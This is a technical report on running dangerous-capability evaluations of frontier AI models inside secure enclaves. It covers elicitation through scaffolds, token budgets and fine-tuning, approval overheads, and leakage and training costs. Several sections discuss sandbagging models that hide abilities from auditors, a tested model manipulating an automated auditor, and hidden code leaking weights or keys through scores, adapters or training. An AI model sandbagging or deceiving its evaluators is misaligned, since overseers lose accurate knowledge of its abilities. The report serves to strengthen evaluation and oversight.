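Repeated submission helped on all five benchmarks, most of all on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools. The score there rose 9.3 points from the first submission to the best result when the scaffold only acknowledged each answer, and 25.2 points when it reported whether the answer was correct. An enclave could run this loop with an automatic checker and send nothing out until the end, so even a test without tools could allow more than one answer per question.

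The scoring was generous, though, because one correct submission counted as success even if the model later abandoned it. Such scoring suits an attacker who can check whether an exploit works, but someone following biological instructions may have no quick way to tell which of many answers is right.

The losses are larger in cybersecurity. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures models by their 80% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier of the tested models, the same increase raised it from roughly 2 hours to 14.

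A fixed token limit affects the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a person would need. In the institute's cyber tasks and in a set of software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, an agent used millions of tokens to do an hour of human work. One of the institute's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Some models were still improving when they reached the 100-million-token limit.

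Newer models also gain more from large token budgets than older models do, as UK AISI found on its own private cyber tasks and on those of Irregular, a security company. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore understate the ability of this year's model by a wider margin. For models released over the past year, UK AISI estimates that the frontier trend in cyber horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

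These studies provide less evidence on how much the scaffold matters. McFadyen and colleagues used only one scaffold, and they acknowledge that purpose-built ones can change a model's score substantially. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best, but this added less than four percentage points. That was one modest change to a simple scaffold, so more elaborate designs could well do better.

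### When fine-tuning teaches the ability

Fine-tuning can also overstate a model's hidden performance, because the training may teach it something new. Taylor and colleagues could check for this because they knew the passwords. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking tasks by 13 percentage points, whereas training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. As measured by the password, then, more than half of the improvement from training was not hidden performance.

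Honest models improved too. One demonstration added 10 points to Baobab's score on a set of hard science questions, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks. The most extreme case was tic-tac-toe, where most models reached almost 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model only had to copy the winning moves from the demonstration.

The procedure may have inflated the gains further. The researchers trained the model for many passes over the demonstration and kept the version that scored highest on the evaluation. When many versions are scored on the same test, the highest score is partly luck. Choosing the version with a separate set of questions would reduce this problem.

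The amount of training needed is a clue to whether fine-tuning recovered an ability or taught a new one. Che and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biology papers, not on answers to the test questions. One update on 64 short examples is unlikely to have taught a model 25 points' worth of biology, so most of that knowledge was probably still in the weights. The long training runs on gpt-oss are harder to interpret, and Wallace and colleagues attribute the biology results partly to new ability. An evaluator can also give a comparison model the same training and measure how much it gains, although Baobab's result suggests that honest models vary too much for this comparison to be conclusive.

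The distinction between revealed and taught abilities is essential for deciding whether a model was sandbagging. It matters much less for judging what a thief could do with the weights, since a thief who can afford the training can use either kind of ability equally well. Someone who can only send prompts will never get the 35-point gain that training gave Oak, so an evaluator who reports that gain as the risk from an ordinary chat service overstates the risk.

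### Matching the test to the threat

Before deciding which methods an enclave has to support, the evaluator and the model owner need to agree on which threat they are assessing.

| Threat | What the attacker can do | What the test should include |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse through an interface | Write and revise prompts, retry, add tools | Adaptive prompting, a good scaffold, large token budgets |
| Misuse of a fine-tuning service | Also train the model on chosen data, within the provider's limits | Fine-tuning under the same limits |
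| Stolen weights | Change anything that skill and hardware allow | Removal of refusals, fine-tuning, changes to internals |
| Open release | The same, for anyone who downloads the model | Fine-tuning at the scale of the most capable likely attacker |
| Sandbagging | No attacker needed | Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the tested tasks |

For interface misuse, the strongest objection to fine-tuning is that the attacker cannot fine-tune the model. The evaluator still needs more than fixed prompts, because real users can change a question after a refusal and use as many tokens as they can pay for. A helpful-only model can stand in for jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Wallace and colleagues tested such a version of o3, without its refusals, to get an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from it. Che and colleagues would fine-tune even closed models, arguing that the result gives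 a cautious estimate of what unknown prompt attacks could achieve. This estimate is a reasonable safety margin if the evaluator reports it separately from the prompting results.

For stolen weights, the assessment also depends on who is likely to steal them. A criminal group might fine-tune the model on a few hundred examples, while a state could run something closer to OpenAI's exercise. An open release makes the weights available to both, and the developer cannot recall them if someone later finds a better way to train the model.

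Evaluators need fine-tuning to check for sandbagging even when the company will never give anyone else access to the weights. An ability that a model hides during a test could resurface in ordinary use, for instance if a prompt contains the trigger or the model no longer recognises that it is being tested. A developer could also train a model to fail an audit on purpose, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. In that case, the developer supplying the model to the enclave would have the most to hide, and an evaluator limited to prompts would have even less evidence than the investigators who cleared Cedar.

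## How many rounds of trial and error does an enclave allow?

An evaluator seldom gets a test right the first time. An ambiguous prompt can lead the model to answer the wrong question. The program that reads the answers (the parser) may reject correct ones over their format. Such formatting problems lowered the score in the enclave prototype of Schnabl and colleagues. A scaffold may cut off a tool's output, so the model never receives the line it needs. Sometimes nothing is broken, but the transcript shows that the model came close to solving the task, and the evaluator wants to try again with a hint or a larger token budget.

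Government testers also work by trial and error. In a pilot exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the American, British and Singaporean teams recorded their settings, such as the randomness and maximum length of answers, so that members could discuss how they had affected the results. After the first runs, the teams debugged the code together before the wider network discussed the findings.

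Fixing code on an evaluator's own computer takes only as long as editing a file and rerunning the program, but in an enclave where both parties have to approve all code, the evaluator has to submit each fix as a new job for the other party to read.

### What approval adds to each round

The 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2 gives an idea of the cost. Trask and colleagues timed one job at 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even though everyone who had to agree was on the same call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the code and delivering the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 26 minutes and 52 seconds, 96% of the total, putting the computation together and approving it. For 100 successive revisions at that rate:

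100 × 26 min 52 s ≈ 45 hours

That is more than a 40-hour week, and both organisations need staff on the call throughout. With two people from each side, that takes about 180 person-hours.

The figure could fall with practice. The 27 minutes included writing the computation, and a reviewer who has already approved a program needs to read only the changed lines. Participants also found that the process showed them a lot of technical detail, and they wanted something as simple as the lock icon browsers show for a secure connection.

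The figure could well rise when real secrets are involved. A reviewer's oversight in 2024 would have exposed a public model or five rows of public data, while the same oversight in 2026 could have exposed Google's weights or MLCommons' unused prompts. In their report on the later pilots, Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing overhead, but they give no approval times. OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for work on the pilots, which suggests that several departments were involved.

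Reviewers may also work in different time zones. The 2026 procedure lets each side download the other's code and send its approval separately, so nobody has to join a call. But a round could still take a day if a reviewer has a question. If it is sent from London at 5 p.m., it arrives in San Francisco at 9 a.m., and the answer comes after the London reviewer has left work.

The table shows how much depends on this. It assumes that staff spend eight hours a day only approving jobs, so the numbers of rounds are upper limits. The 27 minutes is the only measured figure.

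| Time per approval | 100 rounds take | Rounds in 5 working days | Rounds in 20 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 hours | 480 | 1,920 |
| 27 minutes (2024 rehearsal) | 45 hours | 89 | 357 |
| 1 working day | 100 working days | 5 | 20 |

Five business days and 20 business days are both realistic lengths for an outside evaluation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025. For Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research had less than a week. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

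Short testing windows limit trial and error even without an enclave. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to adapt their methods, build scaffolds for the model or rerun failed tests. In an enclave, approvals would use up part of that time. A longer window takes more of the developer's staff time and can delay the release. The model may also change so much during the 20 days that the evaluator tests a different version from the one the company releases. Switching to the newer version in an enclave would require another upload and probably another approval.

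A company could speed up an evaluation by appointing one person to coordinate it, which Charnock and colleagues suggest as a way to reduce the burden on the company's staff. This would help most if that person also had the authority to approve jobs.

### What fewer rounds do to detection

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each attempt to bring it out succeeds with probability p, independently of the other attempts. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

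1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts | p = 0.2 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% |

If the evaluator gets one approval a day and makes one attempt per approval, a five-day evaluation will miss an ability about a third of the time when each attempt has a 20% chance of revealing it (p = 0.2). If the chance is 5% (p = 0.05), the evaluation will miss the ability more than three-quarters of the time.

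Real attempts may not be independent, which can make success over several rounds less likely or more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the parser has a fault that makes every attempt fail, and that without the fault each attempt succeeds 40% of the time. A single attempt still has a 20% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 50%, compared with 89% if the attempts were independent. Further attempts add almost nothing until someone finds the fault. On the other hand, if the release rule lets an evaluator see why an attempt failed, the evaluator may improve the next one, so that p rises from round to round.

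The parties approve each job, and one job can include several attempts. An evaluator who has ten prompts ready can submit them together and wait for one approval. Changes that depend on the previous result take longer because the evaluator cannot prepare them in advance.

### Debugging on mock assets

The parties can do much of the debugging outside the enclave, on mock assets like those in the 2024 rehearsal. In that rehearsal, researchers could use any Python package in the code they tested on the mocks.

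Mocks are good for catching crashes, misspelled field names and missing libraries, each of which would otherwise use up an approval. They are a poor guide to how the real model behaves. A mock model won't refuse a request or lose track of a long task the way the real one does, and a parser that handles the mock's tidy answers may fail on the first real answer. Mocks will probably help least with agent tests, which depend heavily on how the model uses its tools.

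An evaluator could debug its scaffold on the owner's current commercial model with public tasks, and save the secret tasks for the enclave. The owner would then see the scaffold's prompts, because they pass through the owner's interface. Using an open-weight model on the evaluator's own hardware would keep the prompts private, but that model probably resembles the tested model less. A helpful-only model will usually have no commercial counterpart, so the evaluator may not discover how it behaves until the approved run.

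Mocks can also reveal some of what the enclave is supposed to hide. The more closely a mock test resembles the real questions, the more the model's owner learns about the test. A mock model with the same layers and sizes as the real one reveals its architecture.

### Approving a session instead of a job

The parties can also approve a whole class of changes at once. For example, the owner might review the scaffold, the parser and the release rule on Monday, and the evaluator could then change the prompts, the token limits and the number of attempts for the rest of the week. A new prompt is text for the model to process, so it cannot open a network connection unless the model has tools that can. Such an approval could be a job policy, like those in the 2024 rehearsal, that allows repeated runs, though Trask and colleagues do not report trying this.

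How much the model owner has to approve depends on what leaves the enclave. AVERI received Gemini's complete answers, so it could change how it graded them without asking Google. If only scores leave, the parser has to run inside the enclave with the weights, and the owner will want to read every correction to its code. A looser release rule requires fewer approvals, but the owner has to let more text out.

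With session approval, the owner no longer reviews each run, and small leaks can add up. A score on a test of 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits. If hidden scoring code could reach a 256-bit decryption key, it could leak the whole key through the scores from 26 runs, all under a single approval. Rounding the scores to the nearest ten per cent would nearly triple the number of runs required, but the evaluator could no longer see small differences between prompts. Any limit the parties choose has to apply to the whole session.

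A fixed query budget is one such limit. The parties agree on a number of queries or tokens, and the evaluator decides how to use them. This is simple to enforce and also restricts how much material the evaluator could collect to train an imitation. However, debugging uses up the budget, and long agent tasks use many tokens. Models needed 30 million tokens or more for The Last Ones, so a total budget of 50 million might allow only one serious attempt. The parties could agree not to count runs that crash, if the enclave can distinguish a crash from a failed attempt.

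Deeper access can make a small budget go further. Charnock and colleagues suggest it as partial compensation for a short evaluation, because log-probabilities give more precise results from fewer samples. Suppose a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question half the time. An evaluator who can see only its choices needs 100 samples to estimate this with a standard error of five percentage points:

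√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

An evaluator with log-probabilities can calculate the rate from one query. This works well for one-letter answers but is much less useful for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

### An AI evaluator inside the enclave

The parties could avoid approvals between rounds by putting a second AI model into the enclave to do the evaluator's work. It would read the failed transcripts, repair the prompts or the parser, run the test again and release a short report at the end. People would approve the arrangement once, and each round would then require only computing time.

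Similar designs exist for simpler jobs, such as an "auditor in a box", in which an open-weight language model runs inside an enclave and processes private data from two parties who distrust each other. Both parties write and sign a plan that lists the inputs, every processing step and the permitted output, and the enclave runs only that plan. If a few lines of ordinary code at the end reduce the result to yes or no, at most one bit leaves the enclave per run, whatever the model does.

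A plan written in advance suits narrow questions, such as whether a company trained on a certain kind of data. An evaluator searching for a dangerous ability cannot write down every step beforehand, so the plan would have to leave room to improvise.

Because the auditor's weights are open, both parties can inspect the model, but either can also practise on its own copy until it finds text that manipulates the auditor. In a capability evaluation, the auditor would have to read long outputs from the model under test, and a sandbagging model could try to use those outputs to manipulate it.

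Another difficulty is that the auditor's mistakes are harder to correct when it misses an ability than when it raises a false alarm. After a false alarm, the accused party knows it is innocent and wants to prove it, so it can submit further evidence for the auditor to check inside the enclave. When the auditor misses an ability, nobody has both the motive and the knowledge to appeal. The model owner is happy with the result, and the evaluator doesn't know there is anything to contest.

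An evaluator will want more than one bit of information. A form with 20 questions and eight possible answers to each carries 60 bits. It could record which tasks ran, how many runs crashed and how far the best attempt got. It would take five of these forms to hold a 256-bit key.

A written report would be more useful, but something has to check it for secrets before it leaves. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built and tested a system with such a check. It runs a language model in an enclave to answer questions about private data while withholding the sensitive details, and it has two defences:

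- Latent adversarial training prepares the model for hostile questions. An algorithm disturbs the model's activations in whatever way is most likely to make it reveal a sensitive item, and the training teaches it to withhold the item anyway. Only an adapter changes.
- An output filter then checks each answer. A separate model, Qwen3-8B, looks for leaks, and if it finds one, the same model rewrites the answer without the sensitive item.

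Duddu and He tried this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks. A detection tool marked names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers as sensitive. Attack programs with access to these items then searched for questions that would extract them. The table shows how many answers leaked something under these attacks, including paraphrases and encoded text. Each range covers the three models.

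| Task | No defence | After training | After training and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a private document | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% |
| Finding categories shared by private sets | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% |
| Questions to a private database | 80–100% | 4–23% | 0–3% |

The filter was particularly important against requests to describe an item or spell it out. On the database task, training alone raised one model's leakage under such requests from 67% to 89%, and adding the filter reduced it to 5%. In a separate check on 200 test records, the monitor caught between 75% and 98% of real leaks, depending on the model and the task. Duddu and He also ran attacks designed to evade the monitor, and report that these were ineffective after the model had received the training.

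Duddu and He acknowledge that the measured leakage rate is a lower bound, because any item the detection tool missed counted neither as a secret nor as a leak. The judge that looked for paraphrased leaks was a Qwen3-8B model, like the monitor, so it may have missed the same leaks. This is less of a concern for literal copies, which the researchers counted by matching text.

The secrets in an evaluation are also harder to list than names and phone numbers. A report that the model failed because it chose the wrong enzyme contains none of the marked items, yet it reveals something about the question to the model owner. Duddu and He measured leak rates for questions about documents and databases, so those rates may not apply to evaluations of AI models.

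Even a low leak rate is a reason to release one report at the end instead of one after every round. If each report independently has a 3% chance of leaking something, 100 reports have a 95% chance of at least one leak.

Time would hardly be an obstacle, since checking an answer took 8.6 seconds and rewriting it another 29.4, compared with 27 minutes for human approval. However, the defences reduced the models' accuracy on general knowledge and common-sense questions by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points, and a less capable evaluator will probably find less. Duddu and He kept the models small so that everything would fit on one GPU. An automated evaluator would have to share its hardware with the model under test, or the parties would need a larger enclave.

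Their system also signs a record that uses hashes to link the model, inputs and output of each step. Producing this record added less than 0.2% to the running time. An outside evaluator could use a record like this to confirm that the automated evaluator had completed the agreed rounds on the agreed model, without reading the transcripts.

Running time can reveal information. Duddu and He had their model produce a fixed number of tokens for each answer, because an observer could otherwise infer the answer's length from the time it took. An automated evaluator that stopped as soon as it found an ability would likewise reveal its result to anyone watching the machine, so it would have to run for a fixed period whatever it found.

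The parties could test an automated evaluator on models whose hidden abilities they already know, such as the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues, before trusting its negative results. Nothing in that test would need to be secret, so people could read every transcript and see where the search went wrong. Even the human investigators in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game at first cleared a sandbagging model, so a small model working alone should have to pass such a test.

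## Can an evaluator fine-tune a model inside an enclave?

An evaluator could probably fine-tune even a very large model inside an enclave, as long as it trained only an adapter and left the original weights fixed. Training all the weights of such a model would take a cluster of enclaves, and it is unknown how fast that cluster would run. No published trial has tested the capabilities of a company's secret model by having an outside evaluator fine-tune it on secret data in an enclave. The evidence comes from benchmarks of training on confidential GPUs, from attacks on other private training schemes, and from a system that checks afterwards whether a promised training run took place.

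### A run from start to erasure

The procedure would extend the one that Google and AVERI used for prompts:

1. The parties agree on the model version, the training software, a limit on the number of training steps and a release rule. Both check the attestation report and approve the run.
2. The model owner's key service releases the key to the weights. The evaluator uploads encrypted examples for training, a separate set for choosing the best version, and the test itself.
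3. The enclave runs the test on the untouched model.
4. Training begins. The model predicts the next tokens in a batch of the evaluator's examples, and the software computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. It then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each trainable weight, and adjusts those weights slightly.
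5. At intervals, the software saves a copy of the trained weights, called a checkpoint, and scores it on the set reserved for choosing a version.
6. The best version takes the test in the same enclave.
7. The enclave sends out the two test scores and anything else that the release rule allows. It then destroys its keys and shuts down.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) proposes a similar before-and-after comparison to check whether adapting a model to a new task has made it less safe. In a capability test, the comparison would measure how much ability the training brought out or added.

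Training can be very short. Che and colleagues used at most 16 updates to restore unlearned biology knowledge. Working without an enclave and on a larger dataset of 2,048 samples, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (*Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026) trained an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model in 45 seconds. Approval would probably take longer than the training, so one job should include several runs, such as the nine combinations of three learning rates (the size of each update) and three training lengths.

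### Adapters and memory

Suppose that one layer of a model multiplies a list of 8,192 numbers, h, by a square weight matrix W. Low-rank adaptation leaves W fixed and adds two thin matrices, A and B:

hW becomes hW + hAB

With a rank of 16, A has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and B has 16 rows and 8,192 columns.

Parameters in W: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864

Parameters in A and B: 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144, about 0.4% of W

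B starts out filled with zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Training changes only A and B.

For a model the size of GLM-5.1, which has 744 billion parameters, this determines whether fine-tuning needs one machine or eleven. Full training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages kept by the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights.

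Full training: 744 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 11.9 TB

Eight H200 GPUs: 8 × 141 GB ≈ 1.13 TB

Frozen weights at 1 byte each: 744 GB

The frozen weights fit on a single eight-GPU machine and leave about 384 GB free. If the model had 80 layers and the evaluator attached adapters to four matrices of this size in each layer, the adapters would have about 84 million parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, they would need only 1.3 GB.

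Most of the remaining space goes to activations, which the software needs for the backward pass. If it stores one list of 8,192 two-byte numbers per layer and recomputes the rest, each token takes 1.3 MB. The free memory could then hold about 290,000 tokens, or somewhat fewer in practice because the computation needs working space. A batch of 128 examples with 1,000 tokens each should fit.

An evaluator can train a model too large for the GPUs by keeping some of its weights in the main processor's memory, but this is slow under confidential computing because the machine has to encrypt everything that passes between the processor and the GPU. *PipeLLM* (2024) reports that throughput fell by up to 88.2% when a confidential GPU served a model too large for its memory. That figure is for inference, but training that relied on the same transfers would face the same bottleneck.

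Training an adapter may bring out less of a model's ability than full training would. It is probably enough to recover a hidden ability from a few demonstrations, since adapters were among the attacks that worked for Che and colleagues. It seems less likely to match a long, expensive run that teaches a model new skills. An evaluator who relies on adapters should report the result as a lower bound on what a thief with a large cluster could get the model to do.

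### The measured cost of training

The best single-machine measurements come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They trained two models on eight B200 GPUs with confidential computing on and then off, and changed nothing else about the hardware.

| Training setup | Time per step, off | Time per step, on | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
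| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the slowdown in confidential training to encrypted traffic between GPUs, and found almost no slowdown in the calculations. They work at Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker. For comparison, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput for inference on an H100 in *Confidential LLM Inference*.

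Earlier tests found much larger slowdowns. In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a copy of the model, works on different examples and then exchanges gradients with the others. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that protecting these exchanges made training with four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average. Each exchange among n GPUs requires 4 × (n − 1) rounds of encryption and authentication. With 142 exchanges per step, GPT-2-XL needed 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 rounds and ran 41.6 times slower. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger packets reduced the slowdown to about threefold.

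Lee and colleagues had to emulate the encryption between GPUs because NVIDIA had not released the drivers for it. They wrote their own encryption code and checked it on a single H100. The later measurement used real encrypted links, so it deserves more weight for one machine, although the two teams also divided the work among GPUs differently. Neither team measured adapter training, which would shrink the gradient exchanges to almost nothing, but GPUs that share one large model would still have to pass activations to each other in every layer.

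Neither team measured training across several machines, which full training of a 744-billion-parameter model would require. It would need 11.9 TB of memory, or at least eleven machines with eight H200s each. Asad and Grunseid explain that the connection between machines would be slow because confidential mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they normally can. The data has to go from the GPU through the processor's memory to the other machine's processor and then to its GPU, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 GB per second for each GPU.

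Sending the full model's gradient out of a machine would take roughly 19 seconds per step, before any network delay. This assumes two bytes per number, which makes the gradient about 1.5 TB, and all eight GPUs using their paths at full speed. An adapter of 84 million parameters has a gradient of 168 MB, which would take about two milliseconds. Engineers could also split the model by layers so that only activations cross between machines, which would reduce the traffic considerably, so the 19-second estimate does not apply to every design.

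Confidential mode also slows the loading of weights, but a fine-tuning run loads them only once. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped three small models in and out of an H100. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because encryption slowed the loading. An evaluator comparing several fine-tuned versions can avoid repeated loading by keeping the base model in memory and changing only the adapter.

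### Tuned weights contain both parties' secrets

Full fine-tuning turns the original weights W into W + ΔW, where ΔW is everything the training changed. An evaluator who received the tuned weights would have a working copy of the owner's product. An owner who received them could subtract W to obtain ΔW, which depends on the evaluator's secret examples. The owner could also prompt the tuned model to repeat those examples. Prompting may work quite well after many passes over a small dataset, because models tend to memorise text repeated in training.

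An adapter is a separate file, but giving it to the evaluator whose data shaped it would expose information about the model. The adapter's dimensions reveal the width of the model's layers and often their number. At two bytes per parameter, the 84-million-parameter adapter is a 168 MB file, which can carry 76 times as much data as a million tokens of text, so secret training code could hide pieces of the weights in it. The owner can load the adapter onto the base model and question the tuned model, just as it could after full fine-tuning.

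Keeping the file secret isn't enough if the parties see intermediate results. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied training schemes that hide a company's adapter from the customer who supplies the data, but show the customer some of the model's internal numbers or its scores for each possible answer. The attacker builds an adapter of the same shape and adjusts it until it produces the same numbers on the same inputs. With internal numbers from one batch of 32 samples, the copy gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of test inputs. With scores alone, it matched on about 94%, once the attacker had added public sentences as extra queries.

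The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because a model the customer trained on its own data agreed with the original on up to 92.2% of inputs in three of the four tasks. On the hardest task, the attack had a clearer advantage, with 82.9–93.0% agreement compared with at most 72.4% for the customer's own model.

This attacker knew the base model's weights. In an enclave evaluation, the model owner would know them too, but an outside evaluator would not. If the owner could run its own inputs through the tuned model and see the internal values, it could rebuild the adapter without receiving the file. The owner should therefore not have a debugging connection to the enclave during training.

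Gradients reveal more about the training data. For a single token, the gradient of a layer is the layer's input multiplied by an error signal, so anyone who sees the gradient can work out the input up to a scaling factor. In full fine-tuning, the gradient of the table that turns tokens into numbers can reveal even more. If the model uses a separate table for its output, only the rows for tokens in the current batch have a non-zero gradient, so an owner who saw this gradient could list the words in the evaluator's examples, including the names of any toxins.

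The owner also has reason not to let gradients out of the enclave. The adapter's gradients take up 168 MB per step, so the evaluator would receive 46.5 GB over 277 steps. The whole model would take up the same amount of space after the 16-fold compression that Brown and Mazeika consider possible.

Checkpoints can give away gradients indirectly. Under the simplest training rule, each step subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η, so two successive checkpoints θ(t) and θ(t+1) are enough to recover it:

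gradient = (θ(t) − θ(t+1)) / η

Other optimisers blur this relationship by mixing in earlier gradients, and checkpoints taken many steps apart show only the accumulated change.

A loss curve, the record of the loss at each step, is much less revealing. The owner could infer from a low starting value that its model had already seen similar material, and sudden drops may show where each new pass over the data began. The evaluator needs some of this information, since a loss that never fell suggests that the training failed. But 1,000 values of 32 bits each can carry 125 decryption keys of 256 bits. Releasing only the first, lowest and last values reduces the capacity to 96 bits, which is less than one key.

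A fine-tuned model can be more dangerous than either party's contribution alone, for example if it no longer refuses requests and has been trained on specialist biology. Charnock and colleagues warn that fine-tuning access can also teach evaluators how to get around a model's safeguards, knowledge that would help attackers if it leaked. Both parties therefore have an interest in erasing the fine-tuned model.

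To make saved checkpoints permanently unreadable, the parties have to destroy the encryption key. Deleting the files isn't enough, because the machine's operator may have copied the encrypted disk. If the enclave creates the key and keeps it only in memory, every saved checkpoint becomes unreadable when the enclave stops, but a crash then also destroys the unfinished run. To avoid that, the enclave could split the key between the two parties. They could then restore a checkpoint only together, and either party could make it permanently unreadable by deleting its half.

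Erasing the adapter makes it harder to settle a dispute about the result. The parties could keep the original weights, data and settings under seal and repeat the training, but small numerical differences between machines can produce a slightly different model. If they keep the adapter instead, they need a rule on who may load it. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) addresses this problem for adapters in use, and argues that approval must cover the exact model files, settings and adapter states that the serving software accepts.

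### How much control the evaluator gets

The release rule determines what leaves the enclave, but the parties must also decide how freely the evaluator may train the model. The table compares three designs.

| Design | What the evaluator can try | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe | Its own examples, with preset training settings | Little beyond the agreed output |
| Basic training operations | Its own training loop, its own order of examples and many custom losses | Losses, probabilities or answers at every step, if the loop runs outside the enclave |
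| Its own training code | Any method, including losses that depend on activations | The weights, if hidden code finds a way to copy them out |

With a fixed recipe, the owner reviews one training program, and the evaluator supplies only data. This design is the easiest to approve and probably the best for a first trial. It can recover hidden abilities when the evaluator has good demonstrations. However, an owner who chooses the training settings also influences the result. If the learning rate is too low or there are too few steps, the model hardly changes, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability.

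As with an automated evaluator, the parties could first try the fine-tuning recipe on a password-locked model. This check is most informative when the locked model resembles the one under test, because a learning rate that works well for a small open model may not suit a large proprietary one.

Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, already uses the second design, though not inside an enclave. Users write their own training loop and call a few basic operations on openly available models: compute gradients for a batch, update the weights, generate text and save the state. The service handles the hardware and trains adapters.

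An enclave could offer the same operations for a secret model, under a single approval for the whole session.

Such an interface can even support many custom losses without running any of the evaluator's code next to the weights. The enclave sends out log p for each token of the evaluator's examples, where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. The evaluator calculates how its loss L changes with each of these values and sends back one number per token, c = ∂L/∂(log p). The enclave then computes the gradient from these numbers:

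gradient of L = sum over all tokens of c × gradient of log p

At four bytes per value, a million tokens produce 4 MB, about twice the maximum for text and far below the 400 GB needed for the probabilities of every possible token. The method does not work for losses that depend on activations. It also does not work for adding random noise to the weights, a technique Taylor and colleagues tried on sandbagging models.

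An evaluator who needs those methods has to bring its own training code. Tlaie and Farrell use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an evaluator run arbitrary processes on a model without copying its parameters. An enclave could provide this access if it reliably controlled what the code sent out. Trask and colleagues' allow-list was meant to do this, but their pilot did not fully implement it even for inference. Training needs more functions, including ones that change weights and save files, so the list would be longer and harder to check.

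Custom training also gives hidden code a way to bypass the allow-list. The code could train the model to recite secret data in response to a certain prompt, so that the data leaves the enclave as an ordinary test answer. A limit on the amount of text would not stop a short decryption key from leaving this way, so the training code must never have access to one.

### Reinforcement learning needs more inside the enclave

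The designs so far assume that the evaluator has good answers to train the model on. If the evaluator can only recognise good answers, it needs reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own attempts.

The grader contains some of the evaluator's most valuable secrets, including answer keys and scoring rules. It can run on the evaluator's computer, which means the model's attempts have to leave the enclave after every round, or inside the enclave, which means the model's owner has to accept another hidden program close to the weights. For a programming task, the enclave would also need an isolated place to run the code the model writes, with the task's files and tools. If the grader is itself a language model, running it in the enclave takes up GPU memory, and calling an outside company's model instead would reveal the questions and the attempts to that company.

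Training also alternates with long periods of generating text. Many systems keep a separate copy of the model for each stage, but two copies of a 744 GB model would need about 1.5 TB, more memory than eight H200s have. With an adapter, both stages can use the same frozen weights.

Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 problems and the model makes 16 attempts at each, with 10,000 tokens per attempt. One pass would then generate 160 million tokens. The fastest confidential configuration that Asad and Grunseid report for a 229-billion-parameter model produced 5,717 tokens per second on eight B200s. At that speed, one pass would take 7.8 hours. It would probably take longer in practice, because their benchmark used much shorter texts. Many passes could use up a one-week evaluation even if the parties needed only one approval.

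A large share of those attempts may teach the model nothing. A common training method compares the attempts at each problem and reinforces the better ones, so it learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

The evaluator could start with easier problems or give partial credit, but to know what to reward, it needs to see how the attempts fail. It also needs to read some of the successful attempts, because the model may have found a fault in the grader instead of solving the task. If the release rule lets out only the average reward, the evaluator would not see this and might report an ability that the model does not have.

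Supervised training on the evaluator's examples is a better starting point for an enclave trial than reinforcement learning, which would require most of what an agent test needs, plus the training software.

### Checking a run that took place outside the enclave

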